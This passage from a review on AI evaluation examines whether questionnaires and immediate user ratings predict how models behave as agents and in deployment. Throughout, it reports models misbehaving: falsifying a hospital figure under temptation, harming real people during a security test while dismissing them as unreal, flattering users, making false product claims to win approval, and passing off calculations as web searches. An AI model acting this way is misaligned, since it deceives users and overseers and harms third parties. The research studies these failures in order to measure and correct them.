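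One assumption, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call "scaffold-generalization", is that a bare model's answers carry over to what it does with tools inside a harness (also called a scaffold). The other, "situation-generalization", is that behaviour in some real situations carries over to all the others that matter. This second assumption is a problem for most benchmarks, partly because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the step from bare model to agent, where they see four differences.

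A model gets different inputs when it answers a questionnaire than when it works as an agent. Their example is a model that its developer is about to replace. In the questionnaire, the model reads a few sentences saying that it will be replaced tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. An agent in the same position would see a fire safety policy, a folder of files, chat messages about lunch and a cheerful email about the new version. Nobody would mention copying, so the agent would have to work out for itself that there was a decision to make.

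The outputs differ too. A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options, but an agent builds its actions from many small steps, such as opening a file or running a command, and each step may look harmless. The questionnaire also ends after one answer, while the agent sees the result of each step and adjusts. Finally, the internal processing differs. A harness can give the model a memory and prompt it to plan, so the same model may reach its decision in a different way.

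Asking a model "What would you do?" also requires it to predict its own behaviour correctly and report that prediction honestly. Doctors face the same difficulty with a vignette, but they can remember earlier patients.

The Swiss citizenship surveys showed that differences in format don't prove the answers will be wrong, so the question requires evidence. The evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is uneven. Some of it concerns ability, such as the finding that a model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions correctly, while a similar model without tools answered 3.9%. This shows that agents can do more, and so could do more harm, but not that they are more willing to do wrong.

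Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments that compare chat with agent tasks more directly. Models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out when they ran as agents. In another experiment, standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. This supports their further argument that training based on comparing two short responses has the same weakness as the questionnaires. But these results mostly concern how much models misbehave. They don't show whether the model with the best questionnaire score would also be the safest agent, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary.

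### The same model as agent and as observer

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a more controlled test, which gives the same model the same case in two roles. In each of its 248 scenarios, breaking a rule would bring some advantage. In one, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average. The state pays a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus would cover three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can enter 38 minutes, enter 29 or ask for an extension. As an observer, the model reads about Dana and says which option is right. As the agent, it is told "You are Dana" and chooses what to do.

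OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, consistently judged the honest figure to be right. But when acting as Dana, it entered 29 minutes instead in 20 of 32 runs. This is a judgment-action gap, a difference between what a person or model says is right in a described case and what they do in that case.

Reblitz-Richardson then looked at 136 scenarios in which OLMo had broken the rule often enough for a contradiction to be possible. In 19% of those with a clear result, OLMo usually took the action it had judged wrong. The figure was 10% in versions without the temptation, and 58% when OLMo was instructed to break the rule. Because the scenarios were selected using OLMo's own choices, the 19% doesn't estimate how often this would happen in scenarios picked at random.

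The experiment also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option, which is a more sensitive measure than counting choices. These are the average probabilities of the rule-breaking option in the screened scenarios:

| | As the agent | As an observer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the temptation | 44% | 26% | 18 points |
| Without the temptation | 28% | 16% | 12 points |

The temptation itself therefore explains only about 5 points of the 18-point gap (the figures in the table are rounded). The temptation also made the model more tolerant as an observer, so part of the change in behaviour also appeared in its questionnaire answers.

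Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the observer reasoned in writing before answering, while the agent had to reply at once with a single letter. The role by itself makes a real but fairly small difference. When both had to reply at once, the gap on the same scenarios was about 8 points with the temptation and between 5 and 6 without it.

### Same weights, different training

Reblitz-Richardson also tested five models on a larger set of 586 scenarios, including variants, that had not been screened using any one model's behaviour. The table shows how much the temptation widened the gap between agent and observer when both answered at once.

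| Model | Widening of the gap, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.1 | −0.7 to 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.1 | −1.1 to 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.9 |

Two of the five models show a gap between what they say and what they do, and it grows under temptation. The other three show no gap, although the result for Qwen2.5 was inconclusive on the scenarios that tempted it most. All five moved strongly towards breaking the rule when told to, so the test could have detected a large gap in any of them.

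The most informative comparison is between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3, which started from the same Llama-3.1 weights, the numbers a model learns in its initial training on text. Meta and the research institute Ai2 then used different post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Of the two, only Meta's model has the gap. Ai2's OLMo 3 also has it, though, so one developer being more careful can't be the whole explanation. Because new versions of a model often come with new post-training, a questionnaire that predicts the conduct of one version may fail on the next.

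The models were less likely to choose the rule-breaking option when they first reasoned about what was at stake. For Llama, the probability was 30% of what it was after a neutral writing task with the same length limit. For OLMo, whose reasoning usually hit that limit before it was finished, it was 72%. Many agents reason before they act, so a test that requires an immediate one-letter answer may exaggerate the gap between what they say and what they do.

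But reasoning made the models more likely to follow the stated rule, and following it doesn't always prevent harm. Reblitz-Richardson wrote another set of scenarios in which waiting for written approval would let a third party suffer a loss. GPT-OSS-20B openly broke the rule to prevent the loss in 140 of 258 cases without reasoning, and in 65 after reasoning. This change would raise the model's score on a questionnaire that rewards rule-following, though many people wouldn't consider it an improvement.

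In all these scenarios, the models chose actions from a menu. None opened a file or altered a hospital record, and almost every scenario ended after one answer. The experiment therefore changes the model's role but does not address most of the four differences between a questionnaire and an agent. Tulu 3 might well show a gap if it had real tools and a long task.

An earlier experiment by Strakhov and Claude (the AI model is listed as a co-author), which Reblitz-Richardson cites, came a little closer by having nine models act through tool calls. In 47.6% of 351 pairs, the model's action differed from the choice it had made when discussing the same dilemma in theory. But the experiment took only one answer of each kind, and OLMo's judgments changed in 30% of scenarios when Reblitz-Richardson merely reworded them, so a good share of the reversals could be noise. In 48.5% of the reversals, the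 model intervened less than it had recommended, and in 36.5% it intervened more.

### Reported values and chosen options

Related research compares the values models report with the values their choices express. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire in which they rated how much they resembled people described in short portraits. The models then answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about topics such as careers, money and relationships. Each question had four options, each expressing a different value, such as security or benevolence.

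The correlation between the values models reported and the options they chose averaged 0.32. For 47 people who took both tests, it was 0.41, in line with the weak links other research has found between people's stated and real choices. Each profile contains only ten values, so the difference between 0.32 and 0.41 means little.

Choosing an option in a described case is not much closer to action than filling in the questionnaire, though Huang and colleagues call the choices "enacted" values. The low correlations may also reflect the questions more than inconsistency in the respondents. Averaged over all the questions, the models' choices correlated at 0.99 with people's. Perhaps the cautious option is the sensible answer to many questions about personal finance, whatever the respondent values most.

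The ten models also had almost identical choice profiles, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. A test can't rank models that all give much the same answers, even if it is valid in other ways.

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models' answers on a personality questionnaire with their decisions in short described situations, such as how much extra to pay for something. Eleven of the models had a larger gap between answers and decisions than people did. GLM-5 described itself as almost free of neuroticism, with a score of 1.08 out of 5, but its decisions scored 3.39. Neuroticism accounts for roughly 60% of its total gap. Many of the other models also described themselves as more emotionally stable than their decisions indicated.

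The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because Yang and colleagues selected the situations for consistency in humans. Over three rounds, they rewrote or dropped situations until people's decisions matched their questionnaire answers reasonably well. They had good reason to do this, since they wanted situations that measure the intended trait. Even then, the human correlations ranged only from 0.21 to 0.54. The evidence that larger models are less consistent is also limited, as it comes mainly from one model family. The gap rose with size across all four Qwen3 models, but the larger of two DeepSeek V4 models had the smaller gap.

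These correlations also depend on which answers the tester allows. A study of 24 models compared stated preferences with revealed preferences, meaning those inferred from choices, and found that the result depends a good deal on whether a model may answer "no preference". For example, suppose a model has a firm preference in 40 of 100 comparisons, where its statements and choices always agree, and picks at random in the other 60. If it must always pick, its statements and choices will agree in about 70 comparisons. If the same model may state that it has no preference, and the tester drops those comparisons, they will agree in all 40 that remain. If it may also decline to choose in the scenarios, and usually does, there may be almost no comparisons left.

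### An incident in a security test

A test that went wrong in July 2026 provided better evidence on agents. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model took harmful actions aimed at real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI (2026), the actions caused no real-world harm.

The institute's researchers then studied the case in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a summary of its work up to that point, then either let it continue with the task or asked it directly about the people affected. The model often continued even in cases where it said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm real people. Adding evidence that the people were real improved its answers but not its behaviour. Several other models showed a similar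 mismatch between their answers and their behaviour.

This comparison tests much more directly the assumption that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young question. The model was in the middle of a long task with tools, although a simulator supplied the tools' results. It had the same summary whether it was acting or answering, so missing information can't explain the mismatch.

Part of the explanation may be that a direct question makes the model consider harm. When the models continued with the task, their reasoning often didn't mention possible harm. In other runs, it included poor arguments that the people were not real. Reasoning before acting, which helped in the menu experiment, was evidently not enough here. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not test this without details of the training.

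How inconsistent a model appears depends partly on how the tester words the question. Fewer models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the affected person was real, instead of whether the action would do harm.

The study also bears on rank agreement. The models in the main comparison consistently said that the action would cause harm, but differed widely in how often they took it. Scores based on these answers would have been nearly equal and could not have identified the safest agent, which violates Prentice's condition.

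Its figures don't measure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers started from a case they already knew had gone badly, ran the models with some safeguards switched off, and could not rule out that a model recognised the simulation. They left one model out of the comparison because of this last problem.

### What questionnaires can measure

Questionnaires are a reasonable way to measure whether a model knows the relevant norms. When Huang and colleagues told four models to choose the option that best expressed a named value, the models were right 88.7% of the time. Two human experts averaged 91.3% on a sample of 50 such questions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, who object to other uses of questionnaires, accept them as a test of whether a model can predict people's ethical judgments, as long as nobody treats the score as a forecast of behaviour.

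They also accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for a model that only chats. If someone asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague's fraud, the response is the model's behavior, so a tester can judge it directly. If the same model has access to the colleague's files, it can act as well as answer, and the two may differ.

A bad answer to a questionnaire can be a useful warning about how a model will behave, even when it acts as an agent. In 22 of 208 main scenarios, OLMo judged the rule-breaking option to be right and also took it, so a questionnaire would have given a correct warning, as the vignettes did for pneumonia in Bihar. A good answer is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, as the security incident showed. A developer could therefore use a questionnaire as a quick first check, investigating models that fail and drawing no conclusion about those that pass.

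Situational judgment tests, which employers have long used in hiring, describe a realistic situation and score how the respondent handles it, instead of asking for agreement with statements such as "I stay calm under pressure". Google Research proposed such tests for language models in April 2026 to get closer to measuring behaviour. The tests don't rely on a model's description of its own character, which was flattering in the personality study. Answers about situations may also be more consistent. In the study by Huang and colleagues, rewording the instructions changed scores on the values questionnaire by about 9% on average but changed choices in described situations by only 2.5%.

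But a situational judgment test still describes the situation in text, and a model's answers can be stable yet consistently wrong about its behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose checking any such test on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. If the test doesn't detect that misbehaviour, it isn't measuring it. They also recommend including models known to misbehave without such training, and varying the harness and the situation.

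Passing this check would show that a test can identify a clearly dangerous model. Ranking two ordinary models is harder, since both may give excellent answers and differ only in what they do late in a long task. Finding out whether a test can rank them requires running both as agents and comparing the results.

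## Records of deployed use: immediate approval and later results

After a company releases a model, it sees only part of how people use it and what results they get. It has the conversations, some signs of approval or disapproval such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and figures on how often people come back. These records can still show when approval, either before release or at the moment of reading, predicted later results poorly.

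### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. Early usage and feedback had made the problem clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began to restore the previous version on Monday.

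Before release, the update's results on offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each model before launch. Some of them said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

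The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not it has become more useful.

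This case is limited evidence against judging single responses, because the A/B test covered real use, including usage patterns, and did not reveal the problem either. A judge asked whether a given reply flattered the user might well have caught it. OpenAI's accounts give no figures for the A/B test, so it isn't clear how strongly users preferred the update.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it announced changes to its release process. It would add tests for sycophancy and offer some users an early trial phase. It would also block a launch over problems of behaviour or personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions.

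### Approval of conversations that may do harm

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a related problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They asked how often conversations had "disempowerment potential", meaning that they might lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. To protect privacy, a language model classified the conversations and the researchers read only summaries of groups of them.

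Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more frequent when people discussed relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than when they were developing software (below 1%). In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had already adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

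To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, all three kinds | Higher |
| User had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User had acted against their own values | Much lower |
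| User had made a value judgment that was not their own | Much lower |

The low ratings in the last two rows partly follow from how the researchers identified these cases. The classifier often relied on expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret following advice are unlikely to rate it highly.

In the most serious cases, users had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of a false belief that Claude had confirmed, and most of them still held that belief. Asking people to rate a response again once its consequences are known, as some researchers propose, wouldn't help if they never recognise the harm.

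Users weren't offered alternative replies, so their approval doesn't show that they preferred the harmful replies to better ones. They also rated whole conversations, so we can't tell which reply won their approval. Sharma and colleagues separately tested one of Anthropic's reward models. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to pick the best. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as randomly selected ones would be. That is better than users' raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but training with this reward model wouldn't remove the problem either.

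### Who rates and who comes back

Users choose whether to rate a conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and usually few do. Suppose two models each satisfy users in 90% of conversations, and 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up. If 5% of the first model's dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, 64% of its ratings will be positive. If most of the second model's dissatisfied users leave without rating and only 1% press thumbs-down, 90% of its ratings will be positive. The models satisfy users equally often, but their shares of positive ratings differ by 26 points.

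The same problem affects trends. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to leave ratings. As models improve, fewer people complain about simple errors, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of those rated.

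Users also choose which model to use and what to ask it, so differences between two companies' records partly reflect differences between their customers. A/B tests solve this by assigning users to versions at random, but they can't measure what happens outside the chat. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, and someone who sent a message on Claude's advice with disastrous results may never have returned to report them. They therefore treat their rates of actual harm as minimum estimates.

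### Liking a chatbot for four weeks

Researchers can learn more about later effects by assigning models at random and questioning the same people for weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The team adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotion and tried to build a relationship with the user. The table shows how much higher the warm versions scored than the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

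| Measure | Lead of the warm versions, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | 4 |
| How helpful the model was, average over the month | 0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

The first session correctly predicted which versions people would find more engaging a month later, but it overstated the difference nearly threefold. People gradually tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first. If both trends had continued in straight lines, the gap would have closed after another 11 or 12 sessions.

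Early liking did not predict better wellbeing. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups had almost the same emotional and social health, and the margins of error rule out a difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. People did become more attached to the model, especially to the warm versions. But much of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so attachment may not have built up steadily.

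These averages combine different reactions. For 45% of participants, liking and attachment rose together, while 23% grew more attached to the model even as they liked it less. Kirk and colleagues treat the second pattern as a sign of dependency, and estimate that a warm version produced one additional case for every 23 people.

The question that raters answered mattered as much as the timing. Participants rated the warm versions more engaging but not more helpful, and the warm versions did no better on measures of wellbeing. Similarly, participants at first found conversations about their feelings more engaging than conversations about politics, but over the month they rated them less helpful, and those who discussed their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group. Two comparisons are thin evidence, but they suggest that a company that can collect only immediate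 ratings should ask whether a response helped rather than whether people liked it.

Ratings also change as people get used to a model. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model used personal information about the participant and one did not. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personalisation did. First ratings therefore partly reflect the user's inexperience with the model.

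Studies of voluntary use are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, and some may have used it heavily because they were lonely. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed chatbot users twice, links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower wellbeing. Heavy use in the first survey predicted continued use at the second, but use for companionship did not.

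Later effects can also be good. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup were still less distressed than a control group a month later, though the difference had shrunk since the first week. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that after six weeks, users of a wellbeing app had more positive feelings than a control group, but no fewer negative ones. Both tools were built to improve wellbeing, unlike the general-purpose model in the British trial.

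### Harms that need repetition

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, argue that the main long-term risk of sycophancy may lie outside any single conversation, in its effect on users' relationships with other people. Friends and relatives normally disagree with us at times, which limits the damage if an AI model has endorsed a bad idea. But someone who gets effortless agreement from a model every other day may start to find friends less understanding by comparison, which would weaken the relationships that could have corrected the model's influence.

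In a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, some participants discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI and others with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. A third group used an AI that challenged them, and a fourth used no AI. After each session, users of the sycophantic AI felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one, and they rated the conversation as more helpful. Over the three weeks, however, they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for users of the neutral AI.

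The difference is small, and the measure was exploratory. People in the sycophantic group spent no less time with others. Because both groups used an AI, we can't tell from the difference alone whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral AI raised it.

The evidence is mixed on whether the harm requires repeated use. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. In the three-week trial, the shift towards asking the AI for advice instead of close friends and family appeared early and persisted. But participants felt increasingly understood by the AI, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions.

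The British trial offers better support for the idea, because Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who talked to a model only once. A month later, a warm model had produced no detectable increase in this group's wish for AI companionship, but it had increased that wish in the group that talked to a model every weekday. The team didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the difference in results.

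Even if a harm appears only after many conversations, its cause may be visible in one. A judge with clear instructions can mark a reply as sycophantic without following the user for three weeks. But long trials are needed to find out which features of a reply should be marked down. Asking people which AI they prefer won't reveal this. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people briefly try three styles and choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI.

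### Developers who thought they were faster

AI's effect on work is easier to measure than feelings about relationships. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how accurately experienced programmers judge that effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether developers could use AI tools for each task.

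Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The margin of error is wide, from 2% to 39%, but even the low end is a slowdown.

These developers gave their verdict after doing the work themselves. They misjudged how long the same task would have taken without AI, which they couldn't observe. They might have been much better at judging whether the code worked. The trial also didn't compare models, so it can't show whether developers would rank two AI tools incorrectly.

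That slowdown is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a larger experiment that began in August 2025. Developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR believes the true gain is probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take them 20. Such comparisons become harder to run as AI tools improve, because fewer people are willing to work without them.

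Self-reports remain much higher than these measurements. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The survey and the experiments covered different people and periods, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure the error in self-reports. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

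### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

The most direct way to test a pre-release score is to record what it predicts, release the model and count how often the predicted behaviour occurs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies was their forecast. After the release, they applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

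For comparison, they used OpenAI's standard "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Predictions from the challenging prompts were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance. In this comparison, hard test cases were a poor guide to which of two models would show more faults in ordinary use, though they may still be good at exposing those faults.

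The replayed conversations also gave fairly good estimates of the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in how often the model would pass off a calculation as a web search. The predicted rate was 1.7 in 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

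A simpler forecast did almost as well overall. Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that their method would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. It did not do so on their main measure. These are the numbers of categories in which the simulation gave the more accurate rate:

| Change in the real rate | Against assuming no change | Against challenging prompts |
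|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| By less than that | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |

The simulation seems most useful when behaviour changes a lot, which is when a company most needs a warning. But chance alone would produce at least 8 wins in 11 comparisons about 11% of the time. A tester also can't know before release which row a category will fall into.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the test setup and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently. Without these problems, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Using another model's conversations mattered less. This fits Chen and colleagues' comparison of live and replayed conversations, in which another model's history reversed many single verdicts but lowered the average pass rate by only 4 points.

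The forecast also had a fairly easy target, because the checks before and after release both assessed one reply at a time. The study shows that judgments of single replies to realistic conversation histories can predict judgments of single replies in real use. It doesn't show whether users got what they needed. According to OpenAI, the method also can't detect faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

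Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time.

Agents are harder to test this way because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the team had a language model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had no extra information, another model asked to pick the real run from a pair wrongly chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original run, the code from that time and records of past tool responses. GPT-5.4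 also misbehaved about as often in these simulated runs as in real use at the company.

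## Ways to correct snapshot ratings

OpenAI's forecasts predicted how often a model would misbehave in single replies after release, but not whether users would get what they needed. To make ratings better reflect whether users get what they need, researchers have changed the question they ask the judge, the material the judge sees, the simulated user that helps produce that material, and the calculations they apply to the ratings.

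### Asking after the consequences

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about three models, none of which has it. A chatbot that falsely says two of them do will please the shopper until the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on immediate ratings encourages this kind of deception. Someone who rates the chat straight away has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's claims can distort that prediction.

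In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a judge rates the chat only after seeing its simulated outcome. A simulated user first talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy. A language model serving as a "world model" then simulates what happens next, for example that the new television turns out not to have 8K. The world model may make mistakes, but its input doesn't include the chatbot's claims, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

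Liang and colleagues used language models as the user, the world model and the judge during training. They scored each outcome by its "true utility": 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something without the required feature, and, for a suitable purchase, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. After training on immediate ratings, the small model Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71, which is worse than if its simulated users had bought nothing. After training with hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41 but utility was 0.18.

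The team then tested two versions of a newer small model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
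| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, although one of them led most of its users to regret their decision. This is some of the clearest evidence that a large difference in outcomes can be absent from immediate ratings, and that asking the same people later can reveal it.

However, the test suited the method. Participants chose questions from a short menu and read prepared answers, and a table of product features determined every outcome. A world model that had to simulate a month of payroll would have to detect the wrong formula itself. If it failed to, the judge would see a successful payday and rate the response even more confidently. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping a simulation early shrinks by a constant factor with each further step, but their bound doesn't account for errors in the simulation itself.

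Ratings based on real consequences avoid this problem but are slow to collect. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends. When the extension later detects a related event, such as a confirmation email for a trip the user had discussed, it prompts them to say whether they would now change the rating. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 conversations and rated 71 of them a second time. Ratings of trust changed most clearly, and mostly fell, but the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.045). Participants rated six qualities, so one result at that level could easily be chance. A second rating also misses any harm that the user never notices.

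### Reminding people of real costs

Economists have tried simpler changes to the question. When they ask people what they would pay for something, hypothetical bias usually makes the answers too high. The most popular remedy is "cheap talk", a short script that respondents read before they choose. It explains that people often overstate what they would pay and why, and asks respondents to answer as if they were in a real shop. One script describes a survey in which 80% of people said they would buy a product, but only 43% did when it went on sale.

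Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20% on average. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, cite an estimate that stated values average three times real ones, and a 20% cut would still leave them at 2.4 times real ones. Of the 12 studies they examined closely, three found cheap talk effective, four had mixed results and five found no effect. According to Penn and Hu, cheap talk has a larger effect when the bias is larger, so some of the failures may come from surveys that had little bias to remove.

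Other remedies ask respondents to swear an oath, remind them of their budget or give them more time. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues reviewed 56 tests of such methods in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*. Three of the four studies that used an oath in choice experiments found no change in stated values. Giving people a night to think lowered stated values by up to about 40% in health surveys. But in roughly half of the tests, researchers had no real choices to compare with and counted any change in the expected direction as an improvement. This can mislead, as in a study of payments to encourage better hygiene in Africa, where the people who had time to think gave answers further from what people actually accepted.

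The most promising remedy for AI ratings may be a repeated opt-out reminder, which tells respondents at every choice that they can reject all the options. Haghani and colleagues cite an experiment on new foods in which Alemu and Olsen compared hypothetical answers with real choices and found that the reminder removed or reduced the bias. A website could remind voters before each vote that they may press "both are bad". It could also ask them to imagine using the spreadsheet in front of them to pay their staff.

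These reminders can make people more careful, but they don't supply missing facts. A shopper who has sworn an oath still doesn't know whether the television has 8K. Reminders should help most when raters are careless because nothing is at stake, and simulated consequences when raters need information that isn't apparent from the response.

### Continuing each response

A tester can also keep the question the same and give the judge more to look at. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, have a simulated user continue the conversation from each candidate response, usually for a few turns. They score the resulting conversations and use the average as the reward for the response:

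reward for a response = average score of the simulated conversations that continue from it

This method estimates Q, the term in the performance-difference lemma for the average final outcome after a given response. It continues the conversation with a simulated user and usually stops before the conversation would end. The score combines the quality of the final result with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

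One of their examples closely resembles the choice between guessing and asking about duplicates in a customer list. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response provides code that also removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asks what the user needs. A model that judges helpfulness rates the code higher. An automatic check of the result gives both responses zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the simulated user continues each conversation for two or three turns, the question scores much higher.

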